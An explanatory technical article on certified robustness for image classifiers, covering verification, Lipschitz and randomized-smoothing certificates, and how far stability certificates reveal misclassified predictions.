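# Certified robustness as a test for misclassified predictions

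## What a robustness certificate is and how one is computed

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. An image classifier, for example, takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns a class such as "cat" or "stop sign". A robustness certificate, or stability certificate, is a mathematical proof that the classifier returns the same class for every input within a stated distance of a given input. The field of machine learning that produces these proofs is called certified robustness.

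Researchers developed certificates to defend against people who tamper with inputs, but certificates may also help an operator decide how far to trust a classifier's answers when nobody has checked the inputs' true labels (the classes to which they really belong). She may be able to compute a proof that an answer is stable. This does not prove the answer correct, since a classifier can be stably wrong, but correct predictions obtain certificates far more often than wrong ones do. How much a missing certificate means depends on the method used, so the methods come first.

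### Perturbations, boundaries and radii

Most image classifiers today are neural networks. For each input x, the network computes one score per class and returns the class with the highest score. The inputs that receive a given class form a region in the space of inputs. The decision boundary is the surface where two such regions meet and the two highest scores tie.

A perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each number in the input. The two most common measures of its size are the L2 distance and the L-infinity distance. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity distance is the size of the largest single change. The two can differ greatly. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, shifting each number by one level out of 255 gives an L-infinity distance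 of 1/255, or about 0.004, but an L2 distance of about 0.22. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an L2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. These inputs became a research subject when two groups independently found that tiny changes could cause such errors. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one family of certificates, recounts this history. Many early defences worked against the attacks of their day but failed against better ones, so some researchers turned to proofs.

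The robustness radius of an input is its distance to the decision boundary. Every perturbed version of the input within that distance receives the same predicted class. The exact radius is usually infeasible to compute for a large network. A certified radius is a proven lower bound on it. If the certified radius is 0.3, the robustness radius is at least 0.3 and may be much larger.

### The linear case

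The exact radius for a linear classifier with two classes takes one line of arithmetic. The classifier computes a score, w·x + b, and returns one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. If w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (1, 1), the score is 3 + 4 = 7. The score changes fastest when the input moves along the direction of w, at a rate equal to the length of w, which is √(9 + 16) = 5 per unit of distance. Bringing the score to 0 therefore takes a move of at least 7/5 = 1.4, which is the L2 robustness radius. The shortest such move ends at (0.16, −0.12), where 3 × 0.16 − 4 × 0.12 = 0. In general, the radius is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

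The same input has a different radius under the L-infinity distance. Lowering both coordinates by t lowers the score by 3t + 4t = 7t, so the input reaches the boundary at t = 1, at the point (0, 0), and the radius is 1. A radius is therefore meaningful only when the distance is specified.

Much of the later argument depends on whether a radius is sound and whether it is complete. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, call a radius sound if no input within it receives a different class, and complete if every larger radius contains an input that does. For the input (1, 1) in the example, an L2 radius of 1.4 is both sound and complete, ignoring the tie at exactly 1.4. A radius of 1.0 is sound but incomplete, because a slightly larger radius would still be sound. A radius of 1.5 is unsound, because it includes points on the other side of the boundary.

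An unsound certificate is false. Incompleteness is less serious, but it matters to anyone who treats a missing certificate as a warning. For example, if the classifier is stable around an input up to ε = 1.2 but the operator's method can prove stability only up to 1.0, the input fails her test when she requires 1.2.

### Exact verification and its cost

A verifier is a program that takes a classifier, an input and a distance ε, and tries to prove that the prediction is the same for every point within ε of the input. Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample, which is a point within ε that the classifier assigns to a different class. A binary search over ε, running a complete verifier at each step, would find the robustness radius to any desired precision.

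The difficulty comes from the nonlinear steps in the network. Most networks pass intermediate results through a function called ReLU, which replaces a negative number with zero and leaves a positive number unchanged. Each ReLU is thus in one of two modes, and once every mode is fixed, the whole network is linear and easy to analyse. But n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations of modes. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) works through a toy network with four ReLUs and 16 combinations. A network with a few hundred ReLUs has more combinations than any computer could list.

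Two kinds of general-purpose solver can search these cases without listing them. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) treat the network as a set of logical and arithmetical constraints, add the constraint that the class changes, and look for an input that satisfies them all. If none exists, the prediction is stable. Mixed-integer programming turns each either-or into a variable d that may only be 0 or 1. To encode y = max(0, z), it uses four inequalities, with M a number larger than z can ever be in size:

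y ≥ z,  y ≤ z + M·d,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ M·(1 − d).

Setting d = 0 forces y = z, and setting d = 1 forces y = 0. For each rival class, the solver then finds the minimum of the predicted class's score minus the rival's over all perturbations within ε. If every minimum is positive, no such perturbation changes the prediction.

Both approaches are sound and complete, and both can take exponential time in the worst case. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues wrote that exact methods could handle networks of up to about 100,000 activations (intermediate values), but only if the networks had been trained to be easy to verify, which somewhat limited what they could learn.

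### Bound propagation and the answer "unknown"

Bound propagation gives up completeness for speed. Layer by layer, it computes a range that is guaranteed to contain every possible output, rather than the exact set of outputs. If the predicted class has the highest score everywhere in that range, this proves robustness. Otherwise, the verifier returns "unknown".

A stable input can still get the result "unknown". Suppose a network has one input x and the score ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.2), with a positive score meaning class A. Take x = 1 and ε = 0.5, so that x runs from 0.5 to 1.5. Over that range both ReLUs pass their inputs unchanged and the score is exactly 0.2, so the class never changes. The simplest form of bound propagation tracks only an interval for each quantity. It finds that the first term lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and the second between 0.3 and 1.3, and concludes that the difference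 lies between −0.8 and 1.2. Since that interval includes negative numbers, the result is "unknown". The intervals don't record that both terms rise and fall together. Better versions bound each quantity above and below by linear functions of the input, which would solve this example exactly. They too lose precision at every ReLU whose mode can change within ε, and as Meng and colleagues note, the losses accumulate layer by layer.

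Current tools combine the two approaches. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the annual contest in which verifiers work on the same problems under the same time limits. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, starts with linear bounds. If those are inconclusive, it uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts (for instance, by fixing a ReLU in one mode and then in the other), computes tighter bounds for each part, and keeps splitting. For smaller networks it also uses mixed-integer programming. Such a tool may be complete in theory and still run out of time, and a timeout is no more useful to the operator than "unknown". The contest's scoring reflects the field's view that a wrong result is much worse than an inconclusive one. A correct result earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns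 none, and a wrong result loses 150.

The problems set in 2026 give an idea of the network sizes that verifiers now attempt. Two residual networks for CIFAR-100, a collection of 32-by-32 colour images in 100 classes, have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and the tools get 100 seconds per image. Two vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow because the architecture is hard to verify, and the networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The largest image classifier on the list, VGG16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 problems allow only a single pixel to change. A network's place on the list does not show that any tool solved its problems.

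### Attacks bound the radius from the other side

An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the class. The usual method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that most favours a rival class and pulls it back whenever it is more than ε from the original. If an attack succeeds at distance 0.8, the robustness radius is less than 0.8, but a failed attack doesn't give a lower bound on the radius, because a better search might have succeeded.

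A successful attack therefore gives an upper bound on the true radius, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If the certified radius is 0.3 and the best attack succeeds at 0.8, an operator who needs stability at ε = 0.5 can't tell whether the prediction is stable there. One deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition uses only these two methods. It runs an attack first, then bound propagation, and returns "unknown" when neither gives an answer.

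### Lipschitz certificates

A different approach avoids the search by limiting in advance how quickly the scores can change. The logit margin is the gap between the highest class score and the next highest. If F is the list of scores and y the predicted class, the margin at x is F_y(x) minus the largest other score. Suppose also that K is a proven upper bound on how much the margin can change per unit of distance moved in the input. Then the margin cannot reach zero within

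certified radius = (F_y(x) − max_{j≠y} F_j(x)) / K.

The linear classifier is a special case. Its score of 7 serves as the margin, the score changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, and 7/5 again gives 1.4.

For networks, the computation usually starts from the Lipschitz constant L, which limits how far the list of scores can move per unit of L2 distance in the input. The margin between the top two scores can change faster, by up to K = √2·L per unit, because the top score may fall while the runner-up rises. If L = 1 and the two highest scores for an input are 2.0 and 1.3, the certified radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. Once L is known, computing the certificate takes one ordinary run of the network and a division.

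A large margin does not guarantee a large certified radius if K is large or unknown. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but that margin falls to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24.

Finding a good value of L is the hard part. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers always gives a valid bound, but it is often very loose. For example, one layer might double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the next might do the reverse. Each layer can stretch a distance by a factor of 2, so the product is 4. But together the layers leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1 and the certified radius is four times too small. Over dozens of layers, the product can become too large to be useful. Building the network from layers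 that preserve lengths, such as orthogonal matrices (rotations and reflections), keeps the product at 1 and makes the bound much tighter.

For years such networks were small and weak. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) train versions with one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The earlier Lipschitz networks they compare against on ImageNet have 51 to 86 million. They report certified accuracy, the share of labelled test inputs that the network both classifies correctly and certifies at ε. At an L2 distance of 36/255, about 0.14, the two-billion-parameter network reaches 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy. At ε = 1, for which they trained a separate model, the figures are 41.0% and 22.4%. Size is therefore no longer the obstacle, though the guarantees still reduce accuracy considerably. Architecture is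 still an obstacle, because the attention layers of a standard transformer have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer that anyone has certified in this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works without any knowledge of the network's internals. It turns any base classifier into a new one, called the smoothed classifier. To classify an input x, the smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel, runs the base classifier on the noisy copy, repeats this many times, and returns the most common class. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel.

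Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common class, and pB the probability that it receives the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier's answer is constant within the L2 distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of the distribution lies. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.90 and pB = 0.05, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.64, so R = 0.25 × 2.93, or about 0.73.

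The proof considers the worst base classifier consistent with these probabilities. With two classes, that classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. A perturbation of length d then lowers the probability of the top class from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). This stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is the radius the formula gives when pB = 1 − pA. A linear base classifier is itself the worst case, so smoothing recovers its exact radius. In the example with w = (3, 4) and σ = 1, a share Φ(1.4) of the noisy copies, about 92%, falls on the original side of the boundary, and applying Φ⁻¹ to that share gives the radius of 1.4.

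Brau and colleagues show that the formula is also a Lipschitz certificate. After smoothing, Φ⁻¹ of each class probability can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so the difference between two of them can change by at most 2/σ. Dividing the difference by 2/σ gives R. The noise limits how fast the output can change, as orthogonal layers do in a Lipschitz network.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the guarantee is probabilistic. Cohen and colleagues first run 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then 100,000 fresh ones to estimate its probability. If 90,000 of these agree, the best estimate of pA is 0.90, but the true value might be a little lower. They therefore use a lower confidence limit, here about 0.897, chosen so that an unlucky draw of noise produces too large a radius at most once in a thousand times (α = 0.001). They also use the simpler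 formula R = σΦ⁻¹(pA), which treats all other classes as a single rival and gives a radius of 0.63 here. The 0.1% error rate applies only to the radius, not to whether the predicted class is correct.

Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the sample cannot rule out that a rare copy would get a different one, so the radius stops at just under 4σ. The simpler formula certifies nothing when pA is below one half, but the full formula still can. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.45 and pB = 0.20, it gives a radius of 0.18. Using the full formula on real samples takes care because the risk α has to cover the estimates for all classes together, and an even split on ImageNet leaves each class a thousandth of it. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, reduce this penalty by grouping unlikely classes.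 They also observe that certified radii are still much smaller than the robustness found by attacks in practice, so here too a failed certificate is weak evidence that a prediction is actually unstable.

The method treats the base classifier as a black box, so the method itself doesn't limit the size of the network. Certification is slow, however, because it runs the network on many noisy copies of each image. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with a ResNet-50, a mid-sized network, whereas a prediction from 100 noisy copies, without a certificate, took 0.15 seconds. At ε = 1 they report a certified accuracy of 37% on ImageNet, compared with 22.4% for the two-billion-parameter Lipschitz network seven years later. However, their figure comes from a sample of 500 images, and each guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

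The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it, and the two make different mistakes. More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy. In the same experiments, ordinary accuracy on ImageNet was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

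## What a certificate proves about correctness

A stability certificate depends on how the classifier's predictions compare with one another, while correctness depends on how a prediction compares with the true label. Correct and wrong predictions can therefore each occur with or without a certificate. A classifier whose input is a single number is enough to show all four cases.

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, train such a classifier on five examples. The inputs 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to class 0, and 0.7 and 1.0 belong to class 1. The trained classifier returns class 1 from about 0.6946 upwards and class 0 below that, so it gets all five right. Suppose, as an addition to their example, that the true label changes at 0.5. The classifier is then wrong about every input between 0.5 and 0.6946. An operator who requires stability at ε = 0.05 would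 get these results:

| Input | True class | Predicted class | Distance to decision boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.395 | correct, certified |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.005 | correct, not certified |
| 0.68 | 1 | 0 | 0.015 | wrong, not certified |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 0.095 | wrong, certified |

Photographs can fall into the same groups. A clear picture of a cat might get "cat" with a certificate. A cat in poor light might get "cat" without a certificate, because a slight change to the picture would turn the answer into "dog". A fox might get "dog" by a narrow margin, without a certificate. A lynx might get "cat" with a certificate, which means that no change to the pixels within ε would alter that wrong answer.

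The lynx and the input 0.60 are certified-wrong inputs, meaning that they are misclassified but their predictions have certificates. A certification filter accepts predictions that have certificates and either rejects the rest or passes them to a fallback, such as a human reviewer. In the table, the filter rightly accepts the prediction at 0.30 and rejects the one at 0.68, but it also rejects a correct prediction at 0.70 and accepts a wrong one at 0.60.

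### The ball takes the status of its centre

Let f(x) be the predicted class of an input x, and y(x) its true label. The ball of radius ε around x is the set of all inputs within ε of x. A certificate at ε proves that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the ball. We also assume that the true label is constant on the ball, so y(x′) = y(x).

If the prediction at the centre is correct, f(x′) = f(x) = y(x) = y(x′), so the classifier is correct at every point of the ball. If that prediction is wrong, f(x′) = f(x) ≠ y(x) = y(x′), so the classifier is wrong at every point. In the example, the classifier is right everywhere from 0.25 to 0.35 and wrong everywhere from 0.55 to 0.65.

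The proof can't show which of these applies, because it assumes the status of the centre. As Brau and colleagues observe, a certificate for a confidently wrong prediction guarantees only that the network stays wrong nearby. In the extreme case, a classifier that answers "cat" for every image has no decision boundary, so every prediction is stable at any ε. On a collection with ten equally common classes, it is wrong 90% of the time, and all of its errors have certificates. Stability therefore doesn't imply correctness for classifiers in general, and any connection between the two has to come from further facts about the classifier and the data.

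Izza and Marques-Silva prove that if a classifier takes real-valued inputs and returns more than one class, some inputs fail the stability test at every ε, however small. Along a straight line from an input of one class to an input of another, the class must change somewhere, and a point where it changes has inputs of another class arbitrarily close to it. In the example that point is 0.6946. They conclude that attempts to certify robustness are futile. This conclusion holds if "certified" means stable at every conceivable input, but it does not affect the certificate at 0.30, since the ball around 0.30 stops well short of the boundary. For the operator, the result means that any useful classifier will have some inputs that a certification filter must reject.

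### Whether the true label is constant within ε

The assumption that the true label is the same throughout the ball can fail. At 0.52, the prediction is stable from 0.47 to 0.57, but the true label changes at 0.5, so the model classifies some points in the ball correctly and others incorrectly. For photographs, nobody can look up the true label of every image in a ball, but researchers can measure the distance between images with different labels.

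Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a set of classes r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. If differently labelled images are more than 2ε apart, the ε-balls around them do not overlap, so the assumption cannot give any image two true labels. If a cat image and a dog image were only 1.5ε apart, the image halfway between them would lie in both balls, and the assumption would label it both cat and dog.

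Yang and colleagues searched four image collections for the closest pairs of images with different labels. The collections were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes). All distances are L-infinity, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The ε column shows the perturbation size researchers typically use for each collection, and the last column is the training-set distance divided by ε.

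| Collection | Typical ε | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

Every ratio is above 2, though the researchers had to make exceptions for a few images. The SVHN figure holds after they removed three of 73,257 training images (a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image). Restricted ImageNet contained three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. The margin is also smaller than some later accounts suggest. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) gives r as three to seven times ε, but the measured distances correspond to 2r, so r is only about 1.5 times ε on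 SVHN.

A constant label within ε contradicts none of the labels in the data, which makes the assumption plausible for the four collections but doesn't prove it. Someone still has to judge that a photograph of a cat remains one after every pixel value has shifted by up to 8 levels out of 255, though few people would dispute that. Yang and colleagues also point out that they measured samples, not the full range of images that could occur. They write that some dogs do look like cats, but that standard collections are clean and mostly leave such pictures out. Nobody filters the images that a camera takes in the field, so they may include such pictures.

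The choice of distance matters here too. The L2 distance between two images is never smaller than the L-infinity distance, so the Restricted ImageNet figure guarantees an L2 separation of at least 0.180. A certificate at an L2 distance of 1 would require a separation of more than 2. The real L2 distances are probably much larger than 0.180, since two photographs usually differ in nearly every pixel, but we cannot confirm from the table that they exceed 2. *OCCAM* (2024) reports only that images of different classes in the 200-class Tiny ImageNet are typically some non-zero distance apart under L1, L2 and L-infinity. It measures these distances between features that neural networks extract from the images, so they cannot be compared directly with an ε in pixels.

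The assumption that nearby inputs share a label is less reliable outside images. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examines 13 datasets and finds complete separation in eight. In the other five, the classes separate only after 3% to 32% of the examples are removed. Even then the test is lenient, because for most of the datasets the claim is only that r is at least 0.00001. An operator with such data should measure the distances between classes before relying on the assumption.

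Separation doesn't make errors less stable, either. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) notes that an example can be far from every other class and still be closer to some members of those classes than to any other member of its own. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest known example would get it wrong. It could also misclassify every point in the ball around that example, even if the whole ball lies within the true class.

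In principle, separated classes allow a classifier to be both stable and always correct. Yang and colleagues construct one that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member, counting every possible member, not just those in the training set. An input in a class is at distance 0 from that class and at least 2r from all others. Moving the input by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the rest, so the answer stays correct. Nobody has the complete classes needed to build this classifier, and trained networks fall well short of it. The researchers attribute the shortfall to training methods, particularly the large gap between performance on training images and on new ones. At least in these four collections, then, the classes are far enough apart that the errors a filter has to catch are avoidable in principle.

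### A guarantee that needs no labels

Even when an input's true label is unknown, a certificate at ε guarantees that the input was not made by changing, by ε or less, an input that the classifier labels differently. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) propose using certificates to screen incoming inputs for adversarial examples.

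The proof relies on distance being the same in both directions. Suppose an attacker changes x₀ to an input x at most ε away. If x has a certificate at ε, every input within ε of x receives the class f(x). That includes x₀, so f(x₀) = f(x) and the prediction has not changed. Any change of at most ε that alters the prediction therefore produces an input without a certificate, which the filter rejects. For example, moving 0.71 to 0.67 changes the prediction from class 1 to class 0. With ε = 0.05, the ball around 0.67 runs from 0.62 to 0.72, which includes 0.71, so the filter rejects 0.67.

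The operator can run the screen without the original input or any knowledge of the attack. Wong and Kolter describe the screen as having zero false negatives for alterations within ε. It does raise false alarms, because some unaltered inputs lie close to the boundary and others are stable but get the answer "unknown".

Wong and Kolter also note that the network could still be predicting the wrong class. An ordinary misclassified photograph has no differently labelled original behind it. If nobody has altered x, then x₀ is x itself, and the guarantee reduces to f(x) = f(x). The guarantee would establish correctness only if the operator already knew that the classifier was right about the original. She could then reason that f(x) = f(x₀) = y(x₀) = y(x), as long as the alteration left the true label unchanged. But for an unaltered input, she is trying to find out whether the classifier was right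 about the original, and the guarantee doesn't establish that, which is why 0.60 passes.

An attacker can also exploit an error that already exists. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cliff warning that a classifier misreads as a no-limit sign. The detector might flag the original sign, but an attacker might alter the sign so that the classifier still misreads it and the detector no longer flags it. This can also happen with ordinary certificates. The input 0.68 is misclassified and fails certification at ε = 0.05. Moving it to 0.64 puts it 0.055 from the boundary, where the same wrong answer gets a certificate. The guarantee still holds because the prediction never changed.

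### Detecting alterations and classifying them

Florian Tramèr proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) that a good detector of altered inputs can be turned into a classifier that is robust at half the radius, if computing time is unlimited.

Suppose a detector returns either a class or "reject" for each input. Suppose also that it returns the true label for an original input x₀, and either that label or "reject" for every input within ε of x₀. A new classifier built from this detector has no option to reject. Given an input x, it searches the ball of radius ε/2 around x for any point that the detector accepts, and returns the class of that point. If x is within ε/2 of x₀, the search succeeds because the ball contains x₀, which the detector accepts. Any accepted point in the ball is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x₀, so its class is the true label.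 The new classifier is therefore correct everywhere within ε/2 of x₀.

The search could take far too long to be practical, so the result is more useful for checking claims about detectors. Anyone who claims to detect nearly all attacks at ε is, in effect, also claiming to know how to build a classifier that withstands attacks at ε/2.

A certification filter does the conversion in the other direction. Suppose a classifier is correct everywhere within ε/2 of x₀, and the filter requires a certificate at ε/2. Let x be an altered version of x₀ up to ε away. The midpoint between them is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier returns the true label there. If x has a certificate, its class must match the midpoint's, so the filter accepts x only with the right label. For instance, suppose the classifier labels 0.80 correctly and keeps that label from 0.70 to 0.90. If an attacker moves the input by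 0.20 to 0.60, the ball of radius 0.10 around 0.60 extends to 0.70, past the boundary at 0.6946, so the filter rejects it. Both conversions assume that the classifier gets the original input right, so neither applies to inputs that were misclassified to begin with.

### Two meanings of "certified"

Evidence on how often wrong predictions are certified as robust depends on the definition of robustness, and many papers include the true label in theirs. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, call a network robust for a set of inputs only if it classifies all of them correctly. Yang and colleagues use the word "astute" for a classifier that returns the true label throughout the ball. Izza and Marques-Silva, like Brau and colleagues, define robustness by comparing predictions only with the prediction at the centre. A misclassified input can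 meet this last definition, but not one that requires the true label throughout the ball, because the prediction at the centre is already wrong.

The computation may be almost the same for labelled and unlabelled inputs. For a labelled input, Wong and Kolter calculate how far the true class's score can fall relative to every other class's score. For an unlabelled input, they use the predicted class instead of the true one. The two tests give the same result when the prediction is correct, but when it is wrong, the label-based test must fail while the label-free test may pass.

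Certified accuracy also depends on labels, because it counts a certified prediction only if it is correct. The largest *LipNeXt* network has a certified accuracy of 41.2% and an ordinary accuracy of 57.0%, so about 72% of its correct predictions had certificates. These two figures are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 100% of its wrong predictions having certificates. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* similarly argues that evidence of robustness in a safety argument cannot directly support a claim of reliability unless the evaluation uses the true label.

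An experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows how misleading a label-based result can be. They study adversarial patches, which are small square regions where an attacker may change the pixels at will. The defences make copies of an image (36 in the main experiments) with different parts masked out, so that at least one mask covers the patch wherever it is. One method, D_OMA, certifies an image if every masked copy receives the true label. If an attacker then adds a patch that produces a wrong answer, the copy that hides the patch is unchanged and still receives the true label. This label differs from the one for the full image, which triggers a warning. A second method, PatchGuard++, also requires the classifier's confidence in every masked copy to exceed a threshold.

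Of the 8,751 ImageNet images that the underlying network misclassified, D_OMA certified one, and PatchGuard++ certified none at any of the five thresholds that the researchers tried. D_OMA certifies a misclassified image only if the full image gets a wrong label and every masked copy gets the true one, which means that hiding any part of the image would have to correct the mistake. Such images are bound to be extremely rare, so the near-zero count follows from the definition and isn't evidence that certification is a good filter for errors. An operator couldn't run the test anyway, because she doesn't have the true label.

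D_OMA does not need a label to issue a warning. It compares the predicted class of each masked copy with that of the full image and warns if any of them differ. With patches 32 pixels wide, which cover about 2% of the image, it gave no warning for 84.0% of the correctly classified images and 37.9% of the misclassified ones, or about 3,300 misclassified images. The rule still has some value, as 8.7% of the predictions without a warning were wrong, compared with 17.5% of all predictions. Agreement between masked copies is not the same as stability within ε, so these figures do not apply to ordinary certificates.

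HiCert, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, certifies about 68% of the misclassified images at a confidence threshold of 0.8. A high rate is desirable here because a HiCert certificate for a misclassified image guarantees that the system will warn about that image and about every patched version that is still wrong. However, the system also warns about 48.6% of the correctly classified images.

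### What a proof of correctness would need

Brau and colleagues write that certifying correctness would require some form of ground truth that the model could use at prediction time, and that no current approach comes close. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2025), in *Proofs as Explanations*, do obtain proofs of correctness, but in place of ground truth they assume that the true labeling rule belongs to a known class of functions and that at most b training examples are corrupted.

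To certify the answer y for an input x, the method considers every function in the class that makes at most b mistakes on the training data. If all of these functions return y for x, y must be correct, because the true rule is one of them. The certificate is a subset of the training examples that forces this agreement.

Suppose the class contains every rule that draws a straight line across a plane and labels one side positive, and suppose no examples are corrupted. If x lies inside a triangle whose corners are positive training examples, no line can put all three corners on the positive side and x on the other, so the three examples prove that x is positive. In d dimensions, d + 1 examples are enough. If one example might be corrupted, two triangles around x with no corner in common are enough, because at least one of them has no corrupted corners. Some classes need far longer proofs. If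 every rule in the class labels exactly one of n possible inputs positive, proving that a particular input is the positive one takes all n − 1 negative examples. Allowing for b corrupted examples makes the longest proof a class can require at least b + 1 times as long.

In the one-number classifier, such a proof has little to do with stability. Assume that the true rule is a single threshold, with class 1 above it, and that the five training labels are right. The threshold must then lie between 0.4 and 0.7. This proves that every input up to 0.4 belongs to class 0 and every input from 0.7 upwards belongs to class 1, but it proves nothing about the inputs in between. The correct prediction at 0.70 therefore has a proof of correctness even though it failed the stability test at ε = 0.05, while the wrong prediction at 0.60 passed that test and has no proof. If one of the five labels might be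 wrong, the proofs cover only inputs up to 0.3 and from 1.0 upwards.

These proofs depend on the assumption that the true rule belongs to a given class of functions. A broader class is more likely to contain the true rule, but it also contains more functions that fit the training data and disagree about x. If the class allows every possible labelling, no new input gets a proof. For photographs, nobody knows a class that is both certain to contain the true rule and small enough to settle the labels of new images. An operator who wants to learn about correctness from stability therefore has to rely on where trained networks tend to make errors.

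## Why misclassified inputs tend to lie near the decision boundary

There are two common explanations for why errors gather near the decision boundary. Training may put the boundary slightly out of place, or the classes may overlap, so that even the best possible boundary has errors on both sides. Either way, a certification filter should reject errors at a higher rate than correct predictions. Whether any radius is large enough to catch every error depends on which explanation holds.

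### A misplaced boundary

Suppose the inputs are single numbers, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the true class changes from 0 to 1 at 0. A trained classifier has its threshold at 0.1 instead, so it misclassifies only the inputs between 0 and 0.1, which are 5% of the total. These errors all lie between the true threshold and the learned one, so their robustness radii are below 0.1.

If the operator requires a certificate at ε = 0.05, the filter rejects every input between 0.05 and 0.15, which includes half of the errors but only 2.6% of the correct inputs. At ε = 0.1 it rejects every input between 0 and 0.2, which includes all of the errors and 5.3% of the correct inputs. In both cases the filter rejects equal numbers of wrong and correct inputs, one group on each side of the learned threshold. The filter works because errors are rare, so these rejections remove a much larger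 share of the errors than of the correct inputs.

If this explanation is right, no error has a radius larger than the distance by which the learned boundary is misplaced. Better training should make errors rarer and less stable. Errors should also lie close to the true boundary, where people would find the inputs difficult too.

A gap between the classes, like those Yang and colleagues measured in image collections, reduces the radii further. If no inputs fall between −0.2 and 0.2, a threshold at 0.1 causes no errors. A threshold at 0.3 misclassifies only inputs between 0.2 and 0.3, so their radii are below 0.1 even though the boundary is off by 0.3.

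Errors can also form an isolated pocket away from the main boundary. Suppose the learned threshold is exactly right, but the classifier also returns class 0 for inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, well inside class 1. At ε = 0.05, the inputs from 0.45 to 0.55 pass, which is half of the pocket. Half of the errors from the misplaced threshold also passed at this radius, but that error region was only 0.1 wide. For an error region of width w, the share of errors that pass is 1 − 2ε/w in a pocket and 1 − ε/w in a strip beside a misplaced threshold. The share is smaller in a pocket because it has a boundary on both sides. However, a well-placed main boundary doesn't limit how wide a pocket can be. If this one were 0.5 wide, 80% of its errors would pass.

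To test whether misclassified inputs lie near the true boundary between classes, researchers need a task where they know that boundary. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built one from computer-generated 60-by-60-pixel images of curves. The classifier has to decide whether a curve crosses itself. A short list of numbers determines each curve, and a program computes the true class. By adjusting those numbers until the true class changed, the researchers could estimate how far an image was from the true boundary.

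A ResNet-34 trained on 66 million of these images, about 55 times as many as ImageNet has for training, classified 98.75% of new images correctly. About 53% of its errors lay within 0.01875 of the true boundary, compared with 6% of ordinary images. The crossing is hard to see in many of the misclassified images. This supports the misplaced-boundary explanation, at least for a network with nearly unlimited data.

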